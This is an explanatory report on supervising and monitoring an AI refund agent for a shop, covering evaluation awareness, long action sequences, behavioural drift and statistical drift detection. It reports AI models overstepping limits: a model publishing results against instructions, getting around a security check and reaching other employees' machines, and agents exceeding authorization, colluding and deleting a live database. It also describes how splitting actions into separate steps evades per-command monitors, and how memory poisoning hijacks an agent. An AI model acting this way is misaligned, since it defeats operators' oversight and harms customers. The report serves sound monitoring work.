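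The shop needs to know how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and so far the measured effects are mostly small. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* cites an earlier experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness. The model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse, but its results on other tests barely changed. Anthropic also suggests an innocent explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and the model may do this in real use too.

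There is less evidence about agents that know they are being observed during ordinary work. In experiments with agents that make market decisions, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that agents generally colluded slightly less after being told of monitoring. But collusion rose significantly in one condition, where the instructions only hinted at collusion and warned the agent that its reasoning would be monitored. These results only weakly support the idea that watched agents behave better, but they show that mentioning monitoring can change an agent's behaviour in either direction.

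These results may not hold for newer models. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Awareness may also depend on the agent's instructions. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave a model several characters to play, and the one written to be wary of exploitation commented most on being tested. This is very weak evidence because each character answered each question only once, but the paper's advice to measure awareness separately for each configuration is sensible.

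The shop can test this directly on its own agent. In the agent's instructions, it tells the agent for a random half of refund requests that a person will check the proposal, and for the other half that payment is immediate. Reviewers still check every proposal, without knowing which half it belongs to. If they intervene about equally often in both halves, the agent's behaviour probably doesn't depend on whether it believes someone will check. With 515 proposals in each half, the shop would have a good chance of noticing if the intervention rate doubled from 4.9%, but not if it rose by a fifth. The test works only if the agent believes what it is told, and an agent that can read the payment queue may work out that someone is still checking every proposal.

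### Whether single actions predict long sequences

When its actions need approval, the agent proposes one refund and waits. When they don't, it may read the complaint, find the order, check the policy, pay the refund, write to the customer, correct the stock count, order a replacement and book the courier. If it gets each of these steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all eight right only about 85% of the time (0.98⁸).

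The errors may well depend on one another. For example, a customer who bought two mugs might complain about one, and the agent might open the wrong order. Every later step can then be correct for that order, and the customer still gets the wrong replacement and the wrong amount. A reviewer who spots the mistake at the start and stops the agent protects the customer, but the shop then has no record of how far the agent would have carried the mistake or whether it would have noticed it.

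A sequence can also do harm when no single step is wrong. Suppose the agent deals with a $90 claim by paying two refunds of $45. Each is below the $50 limit, and two reviewers who each see only one could reasonably approve both. Taneja and Weber's system judges one command at a time, and it missed the dangerous action in all three test cases where someone had split one into separate steps. Three cases are very few, but Taneja and Weber explain that the failure follows from the design, because the danger exists only in the combination of steps.

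Taneja and Weber's trials with published installation instructions also show how much an agent's record can depend on how far it gets in its task. In an early version of the experiment, the agent attempted a forbidden action in 4 of 54 cases. In a later version, where permitted commands actually ran, it did so in 23 of 53. A pilot with execution switched off reproduced the low figure, because the agent spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation. Taneja and Weber had also changed how they chose the instructions, so execution may not account for the whole increase. Operators should still be careful with records from settings where approvals or missing tools regularly cut the agent's work short.

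Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on this problem in November 2026. The paper argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed case of an agent whose tests failed to predict its behaviour on long tasks. OpenAI had built a model to work by itself for very long periods and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. They saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed.

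In one incident, the model published a result outside the company, although it had been told to use only an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and got around a security check that had blocked it. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually given up. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

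OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, known as the trajectory, and can pause the work and alert the user. Finally, it gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

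To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access to the model. Several weeks later, it reported that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards.

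The replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI notes that the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time, because its behaviour is partly random and the company could not reconstruct the situations exactly. If nothing went wrong in a replay, the reason may be that the model never tried. The test also used incidents that OpenAI already knew about and had designed the safeguards to stop, so it can't show how well the safeguards would handle new kinds of incident.

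All the evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. The company doesn't give the number of sessions, incidents or replays, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or work out what several weeks without incidents rule out. It also decided which failures were minor. One of these was an unjustified attempt to reach other employees' machines, which some security teams would take more seriously. But a company has little to gain from inventing failures of its own model, so the incidents are easier to believe than the success of the remedy.

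In a commentary on the report, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argues that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions without making it less inclined to try, and that a more capable model would find ways that the monitor misses. The criticism is not entirely fair, because OpenAI reported that training the model to remember instructions kept it compliant over longer runs. However, the company published no figures on how often the model still tries to get around restrictions.

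A baseline taken from the quiet weeks would measure the model and its monitor together, just as the shop's 2% measures its agent and its reviewers together. To know whether the model itself had improved, OpenAI would have to count the attempts the monitor stopped as well as those that succeeded.

### The case for supervised records

OpenAI reasonably concludes from this episode that limited, monitored use is valuable. Real use revealed problems that no fixed set of tests had, while few people had access and the company could still withdraw the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI later required an initial period of restricted use before staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent. It also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

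Monitoring did not prevent all the harm. Other people had already seen its model's published result and used it in their own work by the time OpenAI withdrew it. An operator can accept that kind of harm from an early announcement, but finding a mistake promptly helps little if the agent has deleted a database.

A supervised record is also more useful for refusing a promotion than for granting one, because the four premises matter only when the record is good. If reviewers had rejected 300 of the refund agent's 1,030 proposals, the shop would keep the reviewers without needing to consider whether the work might change or whether the agent knew that someone was watching.

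A good record under supervision may be enough to justify trying the agent without it when mistakes cost little. By the shop's figures, removing the reviewers would let through at most 50 more known faults every 25 days, each costing less than $50, so the extra loss would be below $2,500. At two minutes a proposal, the reviewers spend about 34 hours over the same period, and the shop may reasonably prefer to save those hours. The estimate could still be badly wrong if the requests get harder or the agent behaves differently alone, so the shop would be wise to start by letting the agent pay only a random tenth of refunds without approval. If the estimate is right, the extra loss in the first 25 days would then be less than $250.

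## What counts as behavioural drift and what does not

Suppose the shop lets the agent pay a random tenth of refunds on its own, and six weeks later the average refund has risen from $18 to $21. The rise is behavioural drift if the agent has become more generous, but not if customers are buying more expensive mugs, somebody has edited the agent's instructions, or the increase is due to chance.

Researchers use "drift" inconsistently. Recent papers apply it to random differences between identical runs, agents that exceed their permissions, and agents that receive unfamiliar requests. An operator that borrows someone else's drift measure should first check what it counts as drift.

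### A definition

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on the same kind of request. Let P₀(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* on a request of kind *x* during the baseline period, and P₁(*a* | *x*) the same probability later. The agent has drifted if the two differ for some kind of request, the difference persists, and the operator has recorded no change in the agent's configuration.

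A change in the mix of requests is not drift, even though it can move the shop's overall figures.

The table splits the shop's 20 reversals between two kinds of claim, then shows two ways the overall rate could rise to 3%.

| Reversals | Broken goods | Missing parcels | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 800 (1%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| After a workload shift | 6 of 600 (1%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
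| After drift | 8 of 800 (1%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

After the workload shift, the agent is as accurate as before on each kind of claim, but twice as many of its refunds are for missing parcels. If the agent has drifted instead, it handles missing parcels worse even though the mix of claims is the same. With numbers this small, chance would also sometimes produce such a gap. To tell a workload shift from drift, the shop can rerun old requests with payment blocked, as it would to check a new model version. If the agent handles them as it did before, the work has probably changed rather than the agent.

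Drift can be an improvement. The agent might start to notice repeat claims for refunded orders, and so propose two duplicate refunds a month instead of ten. The shop should still update its baseline, because if the agent later slipped back to ten a month, the figure would match the old baseline and nobody would investigate.

An agent that handles every refund request with the same model, instructions and tools, and no memory of earlier cases, has no obvious way to drift. If its behaviour seems to change, the likely explanations are chance, a different mix of requests or an unrecorded configuration change. Agents that keep notes or long conversation histories can drift more easily, because past cases affect how they handle new ones.

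### Chance variation between identical runs

If ten customers sent the same complaint about a broken $18 mug, the agent might offer nine of them $18 and ask the tenth for a photograph. This would not be drift if the agent had been just as likely to respond this way a month earlier.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much wording varies when a prompt is repeated. She sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, a setting that should make a model choose its words without randomness, the ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but she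 did not measure change over time.

This measure counts two apologies that differ by one word as different answers, and Nicholson warns that it can also miss a change of meaning. The shop would learn more by comparing the agent's actions, though these vary too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found averages of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs. The models were right on 82–87% of the questions where they used at most two sequences, and on 41–65% of those where they used four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variety.

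Some kinds of variation matter more than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. On a scale where 1 means identical, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for the order of tool use and 0.69 for the details the agent passed to the tools. Tasks with more consistent tool sequences had higher success rates, while variation in the details made no significant difference. The second result shouldn't reassure the shop, because the amount of a refund is one of those details.

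*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the shop's situation. It reports tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, with each task run five times. One benchmark includes customer-service tasks such as issuing refunds. An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including recent ones.

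The shop can measure this variation in its own agent by running a few dozen saved requests ten times each during the baseline period and again later. If the agent has drifted, runs from different periods will differ more than runs from the same period.

### Single acts, configuration changes and attacks

**A single anomalous act.** The agent pays $49 to a customer who only asked where her parcel was. If it handles the same message and others like it correctly when the shop tries them again, the payment was a one-off and not drift. A one-off may still be serious. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, which comparing monthly averages would not have prevented.

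A configuration change can alter an agent's behaviour. For example, a shop might tell its agent to be generous before Christmas, and the average refund rises the same morning. A dated entry in the change log is evidence that the new instructions caused the rise, and the effect should disappear if the shop restores the old ones.

With several changes at once, the cause of a problem can be hard to find even with a log. In March and April 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes, and the underlying model had stayed the same. One change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality and was withdrawn four days later. Anthropic writes that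 because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem.

Suppliers may also change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. It concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, though it had no complete record of real changes to check its detections against. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives an older example, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without a new version number. In the shop's records, a silent change like this would look exactly like drift. If the supplier later confirms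 it, the shop should record a new configuration from that date.

An attacker can take over an agent through its memory. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint, the agent saves it in its notes, and from then on it approves every claim that mentions a certain courier. The change is lasting, but an outsider caused it. The shop can look for the source by removing one note at a time and replaying the affected cases. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses the effect of neutralising each memory as its standard for whether that memory changed the agent's behaviour. Replaying every candidate is too slow for a working system, so it trains a model to estimate the effect in advance. Even a full replay shows only which note caused the change. An honest customer's misleading message could have the same effect, so the shop also has to find out who wrote the message behind the note and why.

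Agents can exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to write a follow-up email but also searches a manager's mailbox for extra material. In the paper's tests of 13 models, the most capable ones exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Each task contained a deliberate temptation, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

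Cao and colleagues call this "authorization drift", but each model's rate hardly varied between repeated runs, so it is better described as a stable bad habit. If the shop's agent had read private customer files since its first day, the baseline would include the habit, and the shop would never detect it by comparing later behaviour with the baseline. The baseline itself therefore needs to be checked against the shop's rules.

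### Drift within a session, over months and across a group

An agent's behaviour can change within one conversation. A shop's agent might refuse a refund at first, then agree to it after the customer argues for 40 messages. The next customer gets a fresh session, so the monthly refusal rate may stay level. To notice the change, the shop would have to compare the agent's early and late decisions in long conversations.

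*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put agents under this kind of sustained pressure while they selected people to contact. The agent dropped an authorised restriction from at least one search in all 15 runs, but went on to contact somebody outside the permitted group in only two. That number rose to four with a longer series of messages, and to 13 when the instructions were vague about the purpose. An operator that counted only completed actions would have missed most of the change.

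Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing as a session gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers in conversations with a service agent. At each turn, the researchers measured how much a model's next-word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, a reference model with the same goal. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. These were short conversations with older models, so the result may not hold for an agent that works for days. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a stock-trading simulation mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A shop that upgrades its model in the middle of a long case could have the same problem.

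Drift that develops over weeks may show only in accumulated results. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. The customers' requests may also have become bolder, in which case part of the change was a workload shift.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by the main way each interaction failed, and classed 56 as accumulated behavioural drift. In another 44, permissions given for one purpose had spread to other purposes. An operator can't use either figure to estimate how likely its own agent is to drift, because reporters cover sudden disasters more readily than slow changes.

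The range of data the refund agent reads might grow gradually. It might begin by reading only the order, then a month later also read the customer's old emails, and later still the records of other people at the same address. Each addition could help it spot fraud, and none would alarm a reviewer on its own. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that this kind of growth is easy to miss because it never looks like an incident while it is happening.

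The shop can count how many records and tools the agent uses per refund and compare the count with the original baseline. Comparing it only with the previous month would hide gradual growth. An increase of 10% a month looks minor each time, but after a year the agent would be reading more than three times as many records per refund.

The steps can also belong to different parts of a process. In an underwriting example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), several steps each resolve one doubtful point with a judgment call. The final step uses a number that no longer reflects any of those doubts to decide where to send the case. Every step passes its own check, but together they make a decision that nobody authorised them to make.

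A group of agents can drift even when each agent's own record looks normal. Suppose the shop runs five copies of the agent with shared notes, and the copies start passing a customer's second message to whichever copy is free. Each copy still pays about eight ordinary refunds a day, but some customers now receive two refunds for one mug. The shop would see this in refunds per order across all copies, but not in any one copy's record. Arora cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a real case of agents that looked unremarkable individually. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, and the danger was visible only in the group. Nobody had a baseline for that group, so the attack illustrates why operators should monitor groups, but it is not a measured case of drift.

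### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposes combining many signs of change into a single number, the Agent Stability Index. The index covers 12 dimensions in four groups, and each group has a fixed weight.

| Group | Weight | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of meaning in outputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
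| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agent selects; their order; the values it passes to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement rate; messages needed for a handoff; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; human intervention rate |

Rath scores every dimension from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, then averages the three dimensions in each group and adds up the weighted averages to get the index. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts it as drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

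The three tool-use dimensions rely on standard statistics. For tool selection, Rath uses the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed number of calls to each tool (*O*) with the number expected from the baseline (*E*):

χ² = sum of (*O* − *E*)² ÷ *E*

If 50% of the refund agent's calls used to be order look-ups, 30% policy checks and 20% requests for photographs, the shop would expect 100, 60 and 40 in the next 200 calls. If it observed 100, 40 and 60 instead, the chi-squared statistic would be about 16.7. If the mix had not changed and the calls were independent, the statistic would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time.

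Rath measures changes in tool order with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If an agent used to look up the order, check the policy and pay, but now skips the policy check, the distance is 1.

For the values passed to tools, the index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the earlier shares *p*₀ and the later shares *p*₁:

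*D* = sum of *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀)

If refunds over $40 rose from 10% to 20% of the total while those under $20 fell from 60% to 50%, *D* would be about 0.047. But if the baseline contained no refunds over $40, *D* would be infinite as soon as one appeared. Even if a tenth of all refunds were over $40, a baseline of 20 refunds would have about a 12% chance of containing none. Neither *D* nor the chi-squared statistic has an upper limit, and Rath doesn't specify how to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, so two operators could compute different indexes from the same log.

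Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The paper's methods section describes simulated histories and synthetic labels, although its limitations section refers to financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which could suggest real deployments. The results show what follows from Rath's assumptions about drift, but they can't show how often real agents drift or whether 0.75 is a good threshold.

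### One score or several

A single index gives a manager one line to follow on a chart, and several small changes in the same direction may add up to a noticeable one. It also reduces false alarms. If the shop watched 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

But an index can hide a serious change in one measure. In Rath's index, the human intervention rate and two other measures equally share a weight of 0.20. If the intervention rate's score fell from 1 to 0 while every other score stayed at 1, the index would fall only to 0.93. Even if all three scores fell to 0, the index would be 0.80, which would not trigger an alarm. The shop also has only one agent, so the quarter of the index that measures coordination between agents would be meaningless.

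Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a good average. They recommend treating any decline in safety separately, as a breach of a hard limit.

A pilot of Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice framework provides a small example with real model outputs. An AI judge scored an agent's answers to professional questions on six qualities: fit with the expert's method, style, grounding in approved sources, actionability (whether the answer gives a clear next step), sensitivity to context, and respect for safety boundaries. The mean score fell by only 0.027, from 0.957 on familiar topics to 0.930 after the topic changed. But after the change, actionability scored only 0.770 and respect for safety boundaries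 0.870, so the other four qualities must have averaged 0.985.

When Weber and Taneja switched to another way of generating answers to the new topic, the mean returned to 0.957 and actionability rose to 0.905. Actionability changed five times as much as the mean. The pilot used about 40 prompts and reported no confidence intervals, and no person checked the judge's scores, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, averaging can make a large change in one score look small, which is a good reason to keep the six scores separate. The shop could most sensibly use an index as a signal to check the separate measures.

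Weber and Taneja's pilot, which they describe as a test of drift, tested a workload shift by the definition above, because they changed the topic and kept the agent's original method. They also list three causes of apparent drift, each of which needs a different response. The human's method may have changed, as when a new manager decides that broken mugs no longer need a photograph. The agent may have regressed and started skipping the policy check. Or the scoring may have changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the AI judge.

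None of these covers the pilot's own change of topic, so the table adds it as a fourth. To tell the four apart, the shop needs to save some baseline requests together with the agent's proposals, the judge's scores and the reviewers' decisions, so that it can repeat each step.

| What changed | Agent handles the old requests again | Judge scores the old proposals again | Reviewers see the old proposals again |
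|---|---|---|---|
| The human's method | Same proposals | Same scores | Different decisions |
| The agent | Different proposals | Same scores | Same decisions |
| The scoring | Same proposals | Different scores | Same decisions |
| The requests | Same proposals | Same scores | Same decisions |

"Same" means within the ordinary variation between runs. Reviewers shouldn't know which proposals are old. The results will also be harder to interpret if two causes overlap. If the agent learns from its reviewers' corrections, a new manager's preferences will soon change its proposals as well, and the shop will need the dates of both changes to work out which came first.

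## Detecting drift when a valid baseline exists

Suppose the shop postpones the promotion and keeps a reviewer on every refund. The old record remains a valid baseline as long as the agent's autonomy level and configuration stay the same, so the shop can compare each new week's reversal rate with the baseline rate of 2%. After a promotion, the shop could use the same methods once it had collected a new baseline at the higher autonomy level.

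*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) outlines a general procedure in which the operator chooses a score, estimates how it normally behaves, and applies a rule that raises an alarm when the score departs from this for long enough. Xie argues for the approach but reports no experiments. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from hospitals, which use them to monitor surgeons. A surgical complication resembles a reversed refund in that it either happens or doesn't, and may only be discovered weeks later.

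### False alarms and detection delay

At a 2% reversal rate, the shop should expect four reversals in a week of 200 refunds, but by chance some weeks will have one and others seven. The shop has to decide how many reversals should raise an alarm. The table compares four possible limits, assuming the refunds are independent.

| Reversals that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms (rate still 2%) | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate doubles to 4% | Average wait for that alarm |
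|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.7 weeks | 90% | 1.1 weeks |
| 8 or more | 20 weeks | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 or more | 134 weeks | 28% | 3.6 weeks |
| 11 or more | 395 weeks | 18% | 5.6 weeks |

A low limit catches the doubling almost at once but raises an alarm in more than a third of ordinary weeks. A high limit almost never raises a false alarm, but it takes over a month to detect a real change. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this trade-off between false alarms and detection delay a central problem in designing such methods. Statisticians describe both with the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. In a good method, it is long when nothing has changed and short after a change.

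The right limit depends on how much harm missed drift and false alarms would each do. A doubled reversal rate means four extra wrong refunds a week, which cost the shop less than $200. A false alarm might take up a staff member's afternoon with reading old refunds, and after several false alarms people will stop reading. The shop can therefore set a fairly high limit for refunds. It may prefer a lower limit, with more false alarms, for address changes, because a mistake there may send a parcel to a stranger.

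### Control charts

The limit of ten reversals comes from the most common type of control chart for proportions, the p-chart. The operator plots the rate for each period and investigates any point outside the limits. University of Minnesota Morris' *7.4.1 P Chart* gives the standard limits, which lie three standard deviations (three "sigma") above and below the baseline rate *p*, where *n* is the number of refunds in the period:

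upper limit = *p* + 3 √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 0.02 + 3 √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0497

The upper limit is about 5%, or 9.94 reversals, so ten reversals in a week would cross it. The lower limit would be below zero, so the weekly chart can never signal an improvement. With 400 refunds in a week, the upper limit would fall to 4.1%, because the rate varies less by chance in larger samples.

If the weekly rates followed a bell curve, they would exceed the upper three-sigma limit by chance about once in 740 weeks. They actually exceed it once in 134 weeks, because the distribution of such small counts has a longer tail on the high side. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, also describes how to set limits from a chosen probability of a false alarm. For a fault as rare as a reversal, this is better than using three sigma.

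When the rate doubles, the weekly chart raises an alarm in only 28% of weeks, so it has about a 27% chance of missing the change for four weeks in a row. If the shop groups refunds by month instead, each point covers 800 refunds, the limit is 28 reversals, and a doubled rate would cross it about 79% of the time. But the first alarm could then come only after four weeks, and would take about five weeks on average.

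The chart's main weakness is that it tests each point separately. If the shop had 8, 9, 8 and 9 reversals in four successive weeks, the total would be 34 against an expected 16, but the weekly chart would raise no alarm.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across refunds. The shop keeps a running score, *S*, that starts at zero, and updates it after each refund:

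*S* = max(0, *S* + *w*)

The value of *w* depends on what happened to the refund. It compares how likely that outcome is at the rate the shop wants to detect, 4%, with how likely it is at the baseline rate of 2%:

- If the shop reversed the refund, *w* = ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 0.693.
- If it didn't, *w* = ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ −0.0206.

A reversal is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it raises the score considerably. A sound refund is only slightly less likely at 4%, so it takes about 34 of them to cancel one reversal. The shop investigates when *S* passes a threshold, here 4. The table shows the score over a fairly bad period.

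| What happens | Change in *S* | *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sound refunds | None, as *S* can't fall below 0 | 0 |
| One reversal | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 sound refunds | −0.41 | 0.28 |
| One reversal | +0.69 | 0.97 |
| 10 sound refunds | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| Two reversals | +1.39 | 2.15 |
| 50 sound refunds | −1.03 | 1.12 |

Six reversals in a row would take the score from zero past 4, and so would ten within about 150 refunds.

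The score can't go below zero because the agent would otherwise build up credit. After 500 sound refunds, a score without this floor would be about −10, and the next 14 reversals wouldn't bring it back to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, demonstrate the problem in simulations comparing a CUSUM with a popular chart that lets credit build up. In one scenario, a surgeon with a 10% death rate lost six patients in a row, the 94th to the 99th. At the 100th patient, the CUSUM was beyond its limit in every simulation, while the other chart was beyond its limit in only 32%.

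**How long an alarm takes.** Standard approximations give the average run lengths for a threshold *h*. The average value of *w* is about 0.0079 per refund at a 4% rate and −0.0063 at 2%, so:

refunds until an alarm at 4% ≈ (*h* + *e*^−*h* − 1) ÷ 0.0079

refunds between false alarms at 2% ≈ (*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.0063

| Threshold | Refunds until an alarm at 4% | Working days | Refunds between false alarms at 2% | Weeks |
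|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 6.5 | 2,500 | 13 |
| 4 | 380 | 9.5 | 7,800 | 39 |
| 5 | 505 | 13 | 22,400 | 112 |

Each step up adds about three days of delay for the shop and cuts false alarms to roughly a third. The trade-off is worthwhile at first, but the shop still has to choose where to stop.

These figures are approximate because the formulas ignore how far the last reversal carries the score beyond the threshold. Steiner and Woodall report roughly 1,300 patients between false alarms for a chart with a limit of 2.9 and a 5% death rate, where the simple formula gives about 1,000. Reynolds and Stoumbos offer a corrected approximation for CUSUMs of yes-or-no outcomes. A correction of this kind puts the shop's figures at threshold 4 nearer to 410 refunds before a real alarm and 10,000 before a false one.

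If the shop waits ten working days for late complaints before scoring each refund, the detection delay at threshold 4 grows from 9.5 working days to nearly 20. By then the agent will have paid about 780 refunds and got about 31 of them wrong, 16 more than it would have at the old rate.

The shop could save about a week by adding each reversal as soon as it is reported and scoring sound refunds after ten days. This works while volume is steady. If refunds suddenly doubled, reversals would be counted before the sound refunds from the same days, and the score would rise even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

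Reviewers' decisions arrive much sooner. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5, designed to detect a doubling of the 4.9% intervention rate, would detect it after about 200 proposals, or five working days. It would raise a false alarm about every 43 weeks. The shop would still have to find out whether the agent or its reviewers had changed.

At threshold 5, the CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the weekly control chart, but it catches a doubling in about 13 working days instead of about 18. Reynolds and Stoumbos also found that scoring items one at a time detects changes substantially faster than grouping them into a p-chart.

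The gap can be much wider when there are few cases. In *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) simulated a urology practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter, in which the share who received an unnecessary bone scan rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. They set every chart to have a 10% chance of a false alarm in five years. The p-chart took an average of 23.0 quarters to detect the rise, while the patient-by-patient CUSUM took an average of 6.7.

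The fastest method, at 5.5 quarters, was an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages all past results but gives recent ones the most weight. Steiner and Woodall, however, cite a proof that CUSUM scores are optimal when every case carries the same risk. Both findings may hold, because the simulated practice had the higher rate from the start, when a CUSUM is at zero and furthest from its alarm threshold. Inadomi and colleagues also found the p-chart and the EWMA easier to read, since both show an actual rate. A team without a statistician could reasonably display the weekly rate and let software run the CUSUM.

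*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach for surgeons. The chart shows how many more or fewer complications have occurred than expected for that surgeon's patients, and an underlying CUSUM marks the unusual stretches. A shop manager would understand "eight more reversals than expected" more easily than "a score of 4.2".

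### How the baseline and shared causes affect the alarms

The run lengths above assume a true rate of 2%, but the shop estimated that rate from only 20 reversals. If the true rate was 2.5% all along, a CUSUM built around 2% would raise a false alarm about every 2,200 refunds, or every 11 weeks instead of every 39 weeks. If the true rate was 1.5%, false alarms would come about every 55,000 refunds, or more than five years apart. Both rates are well within the baseline's margin of error, so the shop can't know its false alarm rate with any precision.

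In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for counts per period, such as cases of a disease each week. Across the settings they simulated, an unadjusted chart had a 40% to 60% chance of raising false alarms more often than its designer intended. For an average count of 0.1 per period, even a baseline of 1,000 periods left the false alarm rate quite uncertain. They propose stricter limits that allow for the uncertainty, though these make detection slower. On past records of chikungunya infections in travellers, a version of their method that used some knowledge of the disease detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

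An operator can also set the threshold according to how many false alarms it will tolerate. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that simulates many hospitals with no change in performance and finds the limit that gives each a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. For a 5% chance over 10,000 refunds, the shop would need a threshold of about 7.1, and it would then take about 770 refunds to detect a doubling. At a threshold of 4, the shop has about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

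False alarms are more common when refunds share a cause, since one damaged van can lead to six reversals in a row. Xie mainly criticises standard methods for treating each output of an AI system as independent, when earlier interactions often affect later ones. The shop can reduce the problem by scoring each case once, according to whether it reversed any refund in that case. Alternatively, it can keep counting refunds and widen its limits. If refunds came in cases of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the weekly three-sigma limit would rise from 10 reversals to 16.

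### Changes in the mix of actions

A reversal rate can stay level while the agent changes how it works. The shop can test for this with the chi-squared statistic from Rath's Agent Stability Index. With three tools, a value above 6 would be unusual. The baseline is the same as before, with 50% of tool calls for order look-ups, 30% for policy checks and 20% for requests for photographs.

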